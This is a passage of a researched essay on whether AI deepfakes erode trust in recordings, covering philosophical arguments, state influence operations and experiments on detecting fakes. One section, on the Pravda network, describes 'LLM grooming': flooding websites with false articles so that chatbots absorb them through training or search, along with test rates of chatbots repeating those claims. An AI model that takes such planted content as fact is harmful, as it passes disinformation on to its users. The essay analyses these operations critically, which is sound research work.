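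A denial can cancel the effect of a video with a low likelihood ratio. Suppose the minister in the bribery example denies everything, and a denial is four times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. When fakes were rare, his denial would have lowered the voter's estimate of the chance that he is guilty from 95 percent to 83 percent. Now that fakes are common, it lowers her estimate from 50 percent to 20 percent, where it was before she saw the video.

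Rini uses the term "backstop crisis" for a dispute that a recording seems to settle until somebody plausibly dismisses the recording as a deepfake. She imagines Nixon claiming that his enemies had synthesised his voice. She fears that after a series of these crises, people would treat recordings like paintings, which are only as reliable as the painter. In Berlin she once saw a painting of a Sicilian temple she had visited, and something about it seemed wrong. A photograph showed her that the artist had changed the perspective to improve the composition. If she had trusted photographs no more than paintings, she would still have been unsure.

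One objection is that people have known about Photoshop for decades and still use photographs as evidence. Rini replies that losing faith in video and sound would be more disorienting because they feel more like reality. She adds that a person who doubts one recording can normally ask for another, but machine learning makes it easy for a forger to supply one. The second recording is then not independent of the first. If a forger would supply it as readily as an honest witness, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the voter's estimate stays at 50 percent.

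Rini admits that her predictions are speculative, but one early case fits them. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke, and some of his opponents said it was a deepfake. Rini thinks this unlikely, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. It could raise doubt even if the video was real, because the public knew that deepfakes were possible.

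### Did people ever trust the camera alone?

Rini's argument assumes that viewers used to rely on the camera rather than on the people who operated it. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote disputes this. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it, even if she can't name any of them. He argues that viewers of a news video likewise depend on camera operators, editors and publishers, and on the rules these people follow.

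Deceptive deepfakes break the rules and make video less reliable, but people were already editing footage misleadingly, changing its speed and presenting it out of context. Habgood-Coote therefore sees the change as one of degree, which is closer to Fallis's account than to Rini's. He also suggests that testimony could survive even if video became no better than testimony, because people may check several witnesses against one another.

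The history of photography supports him. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert staged pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government, by photographing actors and replacing their heads with those of real Communards. The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards. In 1884 a writer in *Photographic News* reported that newspapers altered every photograph they printed to some degree.

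Journalists dealt with the problem mainly by changing their own standards. In the 1880s "faking" was a neutral word for adding invented details to a story. By the late 1890s reporters who wanted to be taken seriously as professionals had made it an insult, and press photographers later used it against colleagues who manipulated pictures. Faking became less common, although the *New York Evening Graphic* kept printing staged and composite pictures into the 1930s.

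This precedent is encouraging, but it depended on conditions that are often missing online. A newspaper could dismiss a photographer who faked pictures, and it had its own reputation to protect, whereas an anonymous account has no employer and little reputation to lose. Habgood-Coote does give one online example, from 2014, when Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started a hashtag to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. The hashtag helped people identify impostors but did not stop them from opening new accounts.

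Part of his case is also out of date. He stressed how crude most deepfakes were, citing a 2022 fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with his head off-centre on his neck. But his argument about social practices doesn't depend on deepfakes being crude, since photographers were deceiving people long before deepfakes existed.

### A catch-22 for honest politics

In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, Dan Cavedon-Taylor (2025) accepts that competent deepfakes are now almost indistinguishable from recordings and asks why they have had so little effect on elections. In 2023 Ron DeSantis was competing with Donald Trump for the Republican presidential nomination. He ran an advertisement with fake pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a health official whom many Republicans disliked. Half a year later DeSantis suspended his campaign and endorsed Trump.

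One answer is that the technology was not yet good enough. Cavedon-Taylor rejects this because criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice well enough that an employee who knew him sent them money. A fake can also harm a candidate even if nobody believes it, by making viewers associate the candidate with something disgusting.

Cavedon-Taylor's own explanation is that politics already contains so much spin and lying that voters take little notice of one more doubtful item, so forgers have little reason to produce one. This leads him to a dilemma. If politicians became more honest, voters would probably become more trusting, and deepfakes could then do serious damage. If politics stayed as it is, the lying would continue. Deepfakes are therefore a reason against making politics more honest, although he leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it. He presents the dilemma as a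 possibility to prepare for, not a prediction.

Governments that forged money looked for trusted coins to copy, as Frederick the Great did with Russian and Danzig coins. That hardly seems a reason for Russia to have struck worse coins, since good coins were worth having even if they attracted forgers.

The weakest step in Cavedon-Taylor's argument is the move from trusting politicians to trusting political material in general. He calls the connection plausible but gives no direct evidence for it. Voters who had learned to rely on an honest minister might become more suspicious of an anonymous clip that contradicted her. In reply to a related objection, he says that even an honest politician's denial should not settle the matter, because a realistic recording of wrongdoing would still need investigating. That is true, but voters would be more likely to accept the result of an investigation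 in a political system they had reason to trust.

He has a better reply to people who say that reform would naturally include measures against deepfakes. Politicians owe voters a duty and can be voted out for dishonesty, but neither is true of foreign forgers, so making politicians honest would do little to stop forgers.

### Where a record differs from a banknote

$100 notes are interchangeable, so a convincing forgery casts doubt on every note that looks like it. Records concern particular events, which limits how far the doubt spreads. Fake videos of ministers taking bribes do not make a video of a friend's wedding less credible. Harris thinks that even the large number of pornographic deepfakes does little to weaken footage of a politician's speech as evidence.

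People can also compare a record with other evidence about the same event. In the bribery example, three independent sources with a ratio of 4 have a combined ratio of 64, which raises the voter's confidence from 20 percent to 94 percent, almost as far as one video did when fakes were rare. Corroboration makes records harder to discredit than banknotes, at least for public events with many witnesses, but a private conversation may leave only one recording.

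The source of a record is evidence too. Harris compares trusted news outlets to houses where parents know the Halloween sweets are safe, whatever rumours they have heard about other houses. The voter could recover much of the lost likelihood ratio by checking who published the video. But if she watches only outlets she already trusts, she will miss genuine footage from strangers, such as a passer-by who filmed the event on a phone.

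The self-interest that helps keep counterfeiting low is much weaker for public information, which gives an attacker an advantage over a counterfeiter. People check banknotes because they could be left holding a false one, but a person who shares a false video rarely loses anything and may gain followers. Corrections also spread less widely than the original falsehood, as Cavedon-Taylor points out. Even a conscientious voter has little to gain personally from spending an hour checking a doubtful clip, because her vote is unlikely to decide the election.

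The same logic still holds well for organisations that are badly hurt by their own mistakes. A company that follows instructions from a faked voice loses its own money, and a newspaper that prints a fake picture may lose readers. Such organisations have a reason to pay for checks, which also benefit their customers or readers.

The number of fakes matters differently for money and for records. Forged notes can raise prices without anyone noticing them, but fake videos deceive only people who see them or hear about them. With AI, making a thousand fakes takes little more work than making ten, but the public has no more time to watch them. Better software also does not guarantee that people will believe the fakes. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that the credibility of false images is complicated and does not necessarily depend on their technical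 quality.

Large numbers of fakes help an attacker most when people are looking for footage of a particular event. Suppose there are 10 genuine videos of an explosion and 990 fakes. A viewer who opens five at random has about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one genuine video. But search engines and news sites don't choose at random, so the attacker also has to get past their methods for ranking and selecting videos.

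Distrust can spread with far fewer fakes than a flood, because people who expect fakes may doubt a genuine video without having seen a false one. An attacker may need only a few fakes that become famous, which is easier than flooding. Journalists can therefore help him by reporting on fakes that hardly anyone had watched.

When forgers have copied a banknote, its issuer can withdraw the old design and print a safer one, but nobody can recall every video in circulation. Publishers can attach provenance, a checkable account of where a record came from, to new material. That does little for existing footage, so recovery may be slower than it is for money. But records do not all depend on one institution. All Continental dollars lost value together, whereas a newspaper that loses its reputation may leave its rivals unharmed.

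Forged money also pays for itself, as Frederick's coins did. A fake news story may earn some advertising revenue, and a fraudster can profit from a cloned voice, but a government that wants to confuse a foreign public has to pay for the campaign itself. It may then wait months for an effect it cannot measure. AI lowers the cost, so the expense is less of a deterrent, but the government still doesn't get the immediate reward that kept Frederick's mints working day and night.

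### When do states attack a currency?

A government that expects no income from its fakes must weigh the harm to its enemy against the drawbacks for itself. Crespo studied this decision for attacks on currency, using cases from the American Revolution to the war against the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized northern Iraq in 2014. His theory is that states attack a currency when their leaders see a threat to national security, pursue a strategy of subversion, and think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. These drawbacks can be political, economic, military or ethical, and Crespo emphasises how leaders perceive them.

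The condition about costs is nearly a truism, since leaders seldom do what they think isn't worthwhile. It is still useful because it directs attention to what an attacker may lose. Crespo also examines governments that could have attacked a currency but chose not to, cases that a history of famous forgeries would leave out.

The Second World War provides the clearest comparison. The United States forged Japanese currencies on a large scale. General Douglas MacArthur's Pacific command and the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, both took part. Between 1940 and 1945, Americans repeatedly proposed forging the German Reichsmark too, hoping to cause hyperinflation and make German soldiers and civilians lose confidence. The government never carried out these plans, although it regarded Germany as a grave threat and had the ability to forge money.

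Some of the objections were moral. In 1940 Lord Lothian, the British ambassador in Washington, told the US Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, that Britain was not forging German money because the world would regard it as a "particularly odious and dishonest method of warfare". President Roosevelt told the novelist John Steinbeck that killing was acceptable, but that an attack on money threatened "something dearer than life to many people". But moral disgust cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans still forged Japanese money.

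Fear of retaliation also influenced the British decision, but Germany forged British and American notes anyway, using slave labour. The statements of 1940 also do not explain why the Americans were still refusing to forge Reichsmarks in 1945. By then the United States had been fighting Germany for more than three years, and its leaders may have weighed the drawbacks differently.

Allies can suffer too. During the Gulf War of 1990–1991, the United States considered circulating propaganda banknotes against Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler. It dropped the idea after allied governments warned that the notes might destabilise the whole region's economy.

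Fake recordings could spread distrust further than counterfeit money does. Forging Japanese money gave nobody a reason to doubt the dollar, but people who learn that one government's videos are fake may wonder about another's. The attacker's own citizens may use the same platforms and become suspicious too. If the attacking government later published a genuine recording of an atrocity by its enemy, viewers abroad could dismiss it because of the distrust its own fakes had helped create.

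Flooding can also undermine an attacker's own deception. Cavedon-Taylor says that Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga make this point in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) with another version of the snake comparison. Harmless snakes that look venomous are safe only while they are fairly rare, because predators eventually stop heeding the warning if there are too many of them. Similarly, if deepfakes became so common that people ignored all videos, forgers would have little reason to make more.

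This reasoning applies to forgers who want people to believe them. An attacker who wants general distrust succeeds once people ignore genuine recordings too. Cavedon-Taylor adds that many voters know their leaders only through recordings, so if they stopped trusting recordings, they would lose their main way of holding politicians to what they had said. He also doubts that people would learn to ignore deepfakes, because early internet users might have thought the same about trolls, who then found new ways to harass people.

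A government that needs foreign support for a war, or has to answer to voters, therefore loses much more when people stop believing recordings than one that controls its domestic news and has little credibility abroad. British officials who feared German retaliation had a valuable currency to protect, but a government that few people believe has no comparable reason to hold back.

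## Has anyone deliberately flooded public channels with AI fakes?

Several Russian operations have put out false news in bulk since 2022, and they now use AI for some of it. Researchers know far more about their planning than historians know about the British forgers in New York, because an FBI investigation and two leaks have exposed one contractor's internal documents. Those documents mostly describe plans to make people believe particular stories or to turn people against one another, and plans to make people doubt everything are harder to find.

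### Flooding before generative AI

The political scientist Margaret Roberts described flooding as a form of censorship in her book *Censored* (2018). A government can punish people for publishing information, make the information harder to find, or flood public channels with other material to bury it. In a 2017 study with Gary King and Jennifer Pan, Roberts estimated that Chinese government employees wrote about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary citizens. They praised the country and changed the subject, often when protests seemed likely, and seldom argued with critics.

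Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of RAND, an American research institute, described a more aggressive method in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (2016). Russian outlets sent out large numbers of messages quickly and repeatedly through many channels, without caring whether they were true or even consistent. Paul and Matthews drew on psychological experiments to argue that this can persuade people as well as confuse them. People are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before, and several sources seem more convincing than one, even when they all got the claim from the same place.

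Neither method requires AI. The one Roberts describes doesn't require falsehoods either, because harmless posts also take up attention. AI mainly reduces the number of people an operator has to pay.

### Doppelganger's copied newspapers

The Doppelganger campaign, which began in 2022, publishes false articles on copies of real news sites. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent describes a copy of the *Washington Post* site whose address ended in .pm instead of .com. The false articles carried the name and photograph of a real *Post* journalist, and the menu links led to the newspaper's own site. The bare address led to a blank page or an error. Only full links to the articles worked, and the operators spread these through paid advertisements and social media profiles of invented Americans.

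AI played a small part in this. The agent mentions it only when discussing Facebook ads, for which the operators had apparently used it to make images and videos attacking American politicians.

The evidence of who ran Doppelganger is very strong. Ilya Gambashidze, head of the Moscow public relations firm Social Design Agency (SDA), took notes at 20 or more meetings connected with Russia's Presidential Administration. The notes refer to an "SVK", whom the FBI identifies as Sergei Kiriyenko, President Putin's first deputy chief of staff. SDA's translation invoices also list file names that match headlines on the false sites. An affidavit gives only the government's side, but journalists who separately obtained thousands of SDA files found that they matched the FBI's.

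*Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) reports that the SDA claimed to have posted 33.9 million comments and 4,641 videos in the first four months of 2024. That is about 280,000 comments a day. The agency's records list eight "commentators", who would each have had to write 35,000 a day, so either bots posted nearly all of them or somebody inflated the total. One SDA plan set a target of only 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany together.

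Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents for *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* and concluded that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact. They also found that the SDA had used Western countermeasures to strengthen its position. One SDA paper lists 15 publications about Doppelganger, from sources such as *Le Monde* and Meta, as evidence that the West was worried. A contractor can show a client such coverage even without evidence that its work changed anyone's mind.

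The operation continued despite the publicity and the seizure of domains. In March 2026, the internet security firm DomainTools described the network as having run continuously since 2022 (*Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026*).

### What did the planners want?

The SDA's papers refer to belief more often than to anything else a faker may want. At a meeting in July 2022, participants agreed that they first needed to discredit the United States, Britain and NATO. Somebody at another meeting that month suggested inventing an American soldier who had raped a German woman and added, "That would be great!" Such a story is useless unless people believe it. The agency measured its success by opinion polls. In Germany it wanted support for the far-right AfD to reach 20 percent and the share of people unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory to reach 55 percent.

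A second aim was to provoke conflict. The planners proposed a project called "International Conflict Incitement" to "escalate internal tensions" in France and Germany with fake videos, documents and recordings of telephone calls. They wanted people to get angry with one another, which also requires people to believe at least some of the fakes.

The SDA's proposal for a "guerrilla" campaign in the United States is the nearest thing to a plan to spread distrust. It recommended as little fake news as possible and a great deal of realistic information, while constantly telling people that "the official media will never tell you about it". This message attacked trust in established news organisations to make the campaign's own version more believable. Doppelganger itself depended on that trust. Copying the *Washington Post* is pointless if readers don't trust it, just as Frederick the Great would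 have had no reason to copy a coin that Poles refused.

A second leak, of several dozen files, appeared in May 2026. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) quotes a 2023 plan to deepen divisions among Western elites and encourage protests while "abandoning overtly pro-Russian messages". One leaked message argues that the more influence campaigns Russia takes part in around the world, the stronger its image as a global power becomes. That motive has little to do with persuading anybody, and an operator who has it gains when journalists expose him.

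Many of these files have no clear author, so some may come from the Presidential Administration instead of the agency. This hardly weakens them as evidence of what the state wanted, since state officials oversaw the work.

The same files describe an operation that needed no AI. In September 2025 a team left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, each marked with President Macron's name. The internal report ends with a long list of the resulting news articles. The deception was about who had left the heads, and every photograph of them was genuine, so no test for synthetic media would have found anything wrong.

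### Fakes addressed to fact-checkers

The operators of Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, send their fakes directly to news organisations and fact-checkers. From September 2024 they sent them more than 700 emails, according to *Operation Overload*, a report by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates online deception. They also made nearly 600 fakes that impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. They used AI to generate voices for the videos and apparently also portraits for the accounts of invented journalists.

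*Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examines about 300 of the operation's accounts during the second quarter of 2025. X removed 73 percent of the sampled posts, up from 20 percent in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky removed over 90 percent. The analysts found no substantial response from real users to the posts that remained. On Bluesky, the average post received less than one like. Some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, a sign that bots had supplied the likes, though one TikTok account reached nearly 300,000 views.

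ISD thinks the emails were probably meant to distract researchers from more important work or to provoke articles that would make the operation seem influential. Both aims fit the behaviour, but they are inferences, because nobody has published the operators' plans. The attribution is also weaker than Doppelganger's. ISD grouped the accounts by features such as creation dates, stolen logos and links with bot networks, which are good evidence that the accounts belonged together but don't show who gave the orders. ISD calls the operation "Russian-aligned", and CheckFirst calls it "Kremlin-linked".

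Six hundred fakes could overwhelm a small fact-checking office, even though they would not flood the internet. An operator who wants to waste fact-checkers' time only needs to fill their inboxes, and each fake may take much longer to investigate than to make. ISD therefore decided to report on the operation again only if it gained a real audience or changed its methods, or if a large body of data could help platforms detect it.

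### The Pravda network

The Pravda network comes closest to literally flooding public channels. It consists of about 150 websites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Few people read the articles, and The Decoder noted that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

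So much effort for so few readers makes little sense as ordinary propaganda. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network's main target was probably AI systems. A chatbot could pick up the articles from its training text or while searching the web for an answer. Researchers call deliberately using either route "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots run on.

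NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that they repeated its claims in 33 percent of their answers. The figure spread widely through articles such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers but used the link to support a falsehood in only four.

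The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so their results could both be right. But Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had warned that a claim was disinformation. Their own test was small. Both tests are from early 2025, so neither measures the chatbots of late 2026.

Nearly all 34 citations came in answers to specific questions that closely matched a Pravda story, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. Reliable publishers had written little on these subjects, and the researchers attribute the citations to this "data void" rather than to manipulation. But both explanations could be true, because an operator who publishes thousands of articles will have most success where nobody else has written anything. The researchers also acknowledge that somebody can create a data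 void on purpose. Their results are better evidence of where false articles get through than of what the network's owners intended.

The articles have also reached readers through source lists on Wikipedia and the notes that X users attach to misleading posts, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

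The Pravda network's plan to influence chatbots is inferred, but the SDA's is documented. *Projects 2026*, a translation of one of the files leaked in May 2026, describes imitations of Wikipedia for Germany and Armenia. Staff were to edit 100 articles a month for each, push them up the search results and use them to "train" six AI platforms. The German database already held more than 200,000 pages. These are the agency's own unverified figures, and "training" probably means only getting chatbots to find the pages. But the Armenian plan had at least begun. Reporters found three websites with pages about Armenia copied from Wikipedia, and their hosting company suspended them on 9 June 2026, two days after the country's election.

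### Storm-1516's invented scandals

The Russian network Storm-1516 makes fewer fakes but gets far more attention. Its operators invent a scandal about a politician, publish it on a website that looks like a news outlet, and get influencers to share it. VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign interference online, analysed 77 of these operations up to March 2025. One later fake was made to look like a BBC report about a stolen Cézanne painting and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The American vice president, JD Vance, repeated another of the group's stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

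The French government formally blamed Russia in May 2025 in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (French Foreign Ministry, 2025). It is less certain who directs the group. Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" that the late Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. Several people have accused an alleged officer of Russian military intelligence of funding the group. VIGINUM found further evidence of his links with it but could not confirm that he was directly involved.

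Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* describes websites filled with mass-produced AI text so that they pass for real news outlets when they publish an invented scandal. In Armenia, investigators found signs of automatic translation in articles written in fluent Armenian, including stray Russian words and words that joined a Russian stem to a correct Armenian ending.

Those articles appear in DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), which covers 45 campaigns against Armenia between June 2025 and June 2026. In a sample of 15 campaigns, the posts drew 149.5 million views on X but only 175,781 interactions, such as likes and replies, or one for every 850 views. The most viewed story, about handing over territory, had 24 million views. A story claiming that the prime minister's wife was seeing a Muslim man drew the most reactions,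 with only 7 million views.

Views are weak evidence of influence. X may count a view when a post only passes across a screen, and some of the accounts that spread the stories appeared to be automated. Operators have also paid for promotion, and one American user told CNN he received $100 a post. In the sample, 91 percent of posts were in English, and only two campaigns used Armenian. DFRLab concludes that the campaigns were meant to change how foreigners saw Armenia, so the 149.5 million views are almost no evidence of their effect on Armenian voters.

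NewsGuard counted 30 false claims from Storm-1516 about France and Germany in 2025, with 244 million views in total. That is about one new claim every 12 days, with an average of about 8 million views each. Fact-checkers can examine every story at that rate, so the group relies on a few successful fakes rather than on quantity.

VIGINUM believes that the operators want to polarise public debate and undermine trust in the media and European institutions, ultimately to end Western aid to Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Fake News Flooding Europe* quotes this assessment, which is a government agency's careful inference and not a statement by the operators. The stories accuse particular people of particular acts, which suggests that the operators want them believed. They may also welcome the distrust that follows exposure, but nobody has published a Storm-1516 document that mentions it.

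### Other operators and other wars

The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), recorded 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media accounts. One in four cases involved AI. The service attributed 29 percent of the cases to Russia and 6 percent to China, and did not attribute the other 65 percent to any state. It warns that it does not monitor every region or language, so its figures cannot be used to rank governments by how much they deceive.

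New operations keep appearing. Around the French municipal elections of March 2026, VIGINUM discovered one, which it named Rokh Solis. The Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report* mentions four linked websites that suspicious accounts promoted on four platforms.

Some operators reveal themselves by using a commercial chatbot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes banned accounts that produced English-language material for American audiences. OpenAI thinks they belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators had uploaded a report setting out their objectives and methods for avoiding detection, which is better evidence of intent than an outsider could infer from their posts.

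Israel is also a suspect, along with Russia and China. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran during its war with Iran. A network of more than 50 false accounts on X quickly shared an AI-generated video of the explosion and urged Iranians to free the prisoners. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed the network that October and judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most likely ran it. The evidence was circumstantial and rested partly on how soon the posts followed the attack. In this case, the operators plainly wanted people to believe the video, since nobody would go to the prison because of a video they thought was fake.

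### Fakes made for money

Much of the false material about wars comes from people who want advertising revenue. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels with artificial presenters and automated narration. Most of their output imitates ordinary news, with occasional invented events. The channels had almost two million subscribers.

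Their owners, like counterfeiters, want to make money, which requires each video to hold a viewer's attention for long enough. They have no reason to want the public to distrust video in general. But viewers may learn to distrust it anyway, so a researcher who finds distrust cannot assume that a government planned it.

On the streaming service Deezer, AI-generated music makes up a large share of uploads but a small share of listening. In "AI music toggle lets users filter content" (October 2026), Deezer reported that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent. If 85 percent were still fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams on Deezer.

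Deezer helped listeners bring about this result by labeling AI tracks and leaving them out of its recommendations. Songs also differ from news, because a listener can keep playing musicians she already knows, while someone who wants footage of yesterday's explosion has to look at what strangers have uploaded. The YouTube channels reached nearly two billion views, so mass-produced material can find a large audience when a platform recommends it.

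### When the government alters the picture

A government can also falsify its own records, as the Duke of Braunschweig-Wolfenbüttel debased his own coins. On 22 January 2026 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had taken part in a protest at a Minnesota church. Levy Armstrong's face is calm in the photograph. Later that day the White House posted an altered picture of the same moment, apparently made with AI, in which she is sobbing. A White House official replied that "the memes will continue" when reporters asked about the alteration.

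A second copy of the photograph exposed the fake, and the public could see that copy only because another official had published it. Checking the picture's source would not have exposed it, because it did come from the White House, just as the duke's stamp on his coins was genuine.

Some cases are harder to classify. Since June 2026, the Russian military blogger Voin DV has mentioned one army brigade in several videos that analysts believe or suspect were altered with AI. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* reports that he credited the brigade with capturing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. A Ukrainian observer had reported in March that the brigade's superiors had caught it exaggerating its advances. If the brigade supplied the videos, it was debasing its army's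 records and may have deceived Russian commanders as well as the public. But the blogger holds no official position, and nobody has shown that the brigade made the videos or asked for them.

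## Do AI fakes make people distrust genuine material?

Researchers have tested whether fakes make people doubt genuine news by showing them deepfakes, warnings or false denials and then asking what they believed. People often became a little more doubtful, but they seldom lost trust in the media as a whole, and the few follow-up surveys found no lasting effect. In the largest experiment, newspaper readers who learned how hard it is to spot AI pictures trusted their newspaper slightly less but visited its website slightly more.

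### An early test with a fake Obama

In 2018 the website BuzzFeed published a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump a "dipshit". The comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice, and the second half of the video reveals that it is fake. Andrew Chadwick and Cristian Vaccari (2020), who study political communication, used the video in one of the first experiments on deepfakes and trust. They showed each of 2,005 people in Britain a 4-second clip of the insult, a 26-second clip with no explanation, or the full video. Then they asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that.

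The unexplained clips left more people unsure but did not deceive more of them. Between 35 and 37 percent of those who saw one answered "I don't know", compared with 28 percent of those who saw the full video, which explained the trick. About 15 percent of those who saw the shortest clip said yes, compared with 17 percent of those who saw the full video.

People who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media. The researchers estimated that the unexplained clips, by making people more uncertain, lowered this trust by a tiny amount, 0.015 points on a four-point scale. They found no other effect of the clips on trust. Every participant saw some version of the fake, so the experiment could not show whether seeing a deepfake at all makes people less trusting.

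### Telling real videos from generated ones

Viewers find recent fakes much harder to spot than older ones. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven video generators to make clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They mixed these with genuine clips and clips from two older collections of deepfakes, many of them made by swapping or animating faces. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged muted five-second clips. Half the clips were fake, but the volunteers did not know the proportion.

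| Collection | Genuine clips judged real | Fakes judged real | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ (older fakes) | 75.5% | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| DeepSpeak v2 (older fakes) | 72.8% | 30.2% | 2.4 |
| DF26, all seven generators | 76.0% | 47.4% | 1.6 |
| DF26, the most convincing generator | 76.0% | 74.8% | 1.0 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a viewer's verdict that a clip is real, which is how many times as likely viewers are to call a real clip real as to call a fake one real. A verdict with a ratio of 3.0 is useful evidence, but a ratio of 1.0 makes it worthless because viewers are just as likely to call a fake real. The figure for the most convincing generator comes from only 107 judgements, all of clips it made by animating a frame from a genuine video.

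The volunteers rejected about a quarter of the genuine clips in every collection. Each volunteer saw all the collections mixed together and probably judged them by the same standard, so the similar rejection rates don't show that better fakes leave suspicion unchanged.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested a broader group of 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched nine AI-generated and nine human-made videos of everyday scenes, without sound, and on average classified 62.5 percent correctly. Overall, they showed almost no bias towards either answer, so they were not treating video as fake by default. Participants whose confidence most exceeded their accuracy were more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them.

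Smaller differences between fakes can change how often people detect them. The 87 participants in Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), *Synthetic Realities*, identified 79 percent of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those it had made from a written description. They recognised 64 percent of the genuine clips and rejected the rest. They often mistook scenes of nature for AI.

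How well people spot fakes also depends on the kind of record. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes experiments in which people did no better than chance with still pictures of faces, while one computer program was right about 97 percent of the time. With videos, the programs did no better than chance, but people were right about two-thirds of the time, according to the University of Florida (2026), whose researchers took part. People seemed to notice small oddities in movement, expression and timing.

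These tests probably overestimate how suspicious people are in everyday life, because the researchers asked participants to look for fakes. Someone scrolling through videos may never wonder whether they are real.

*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether fakes make people doubt genuine videos. Some of the 100 participants watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos, while the rest watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched genuine videos. Those who had seen the AI videos doubted the later ones more and were less confident in their own judgements. Labelling the AI videos did not prevent this doubt. The experiment was small, and it measured doubt soon after people had watched several AI videos, when it was likely to be strongest.

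A single AI picture in a news article seems to do much less. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Some photographs had a credit, and some AI images had a label. On average, the choice of picture made little difference to whether people wanted the outlet's newsletter. Many participants could not remember afterwards where the picture had come from, so they had little reason to think worse of the outlet.

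### Calling a genuine video fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who introduced the term "liar's dividend", argued that educating the public about deepfakes could help liars, because people who know more about deepfakes are more likely to believe a false claim that genuine evidence is fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) examines two versions of the excuse that genuine material is fake. Politicians can claim that nobody knows what is true any more, as Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, did when he responded to an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days." Or they can accuse their opponents of spreading the supposed fake, to rally their own supporters.

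In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, the researchers told more than 15,000 American adults about real scandals in which a politician, by then no longer active, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some participants read a report of the remark and others watched it on video. Most then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In four of the experiments, a control group saw no response.

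When people had only read about the scandal, the false claim raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium effect. In the first experiment, 44 percent of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false claim. Even members of the opposing party became more supportive.

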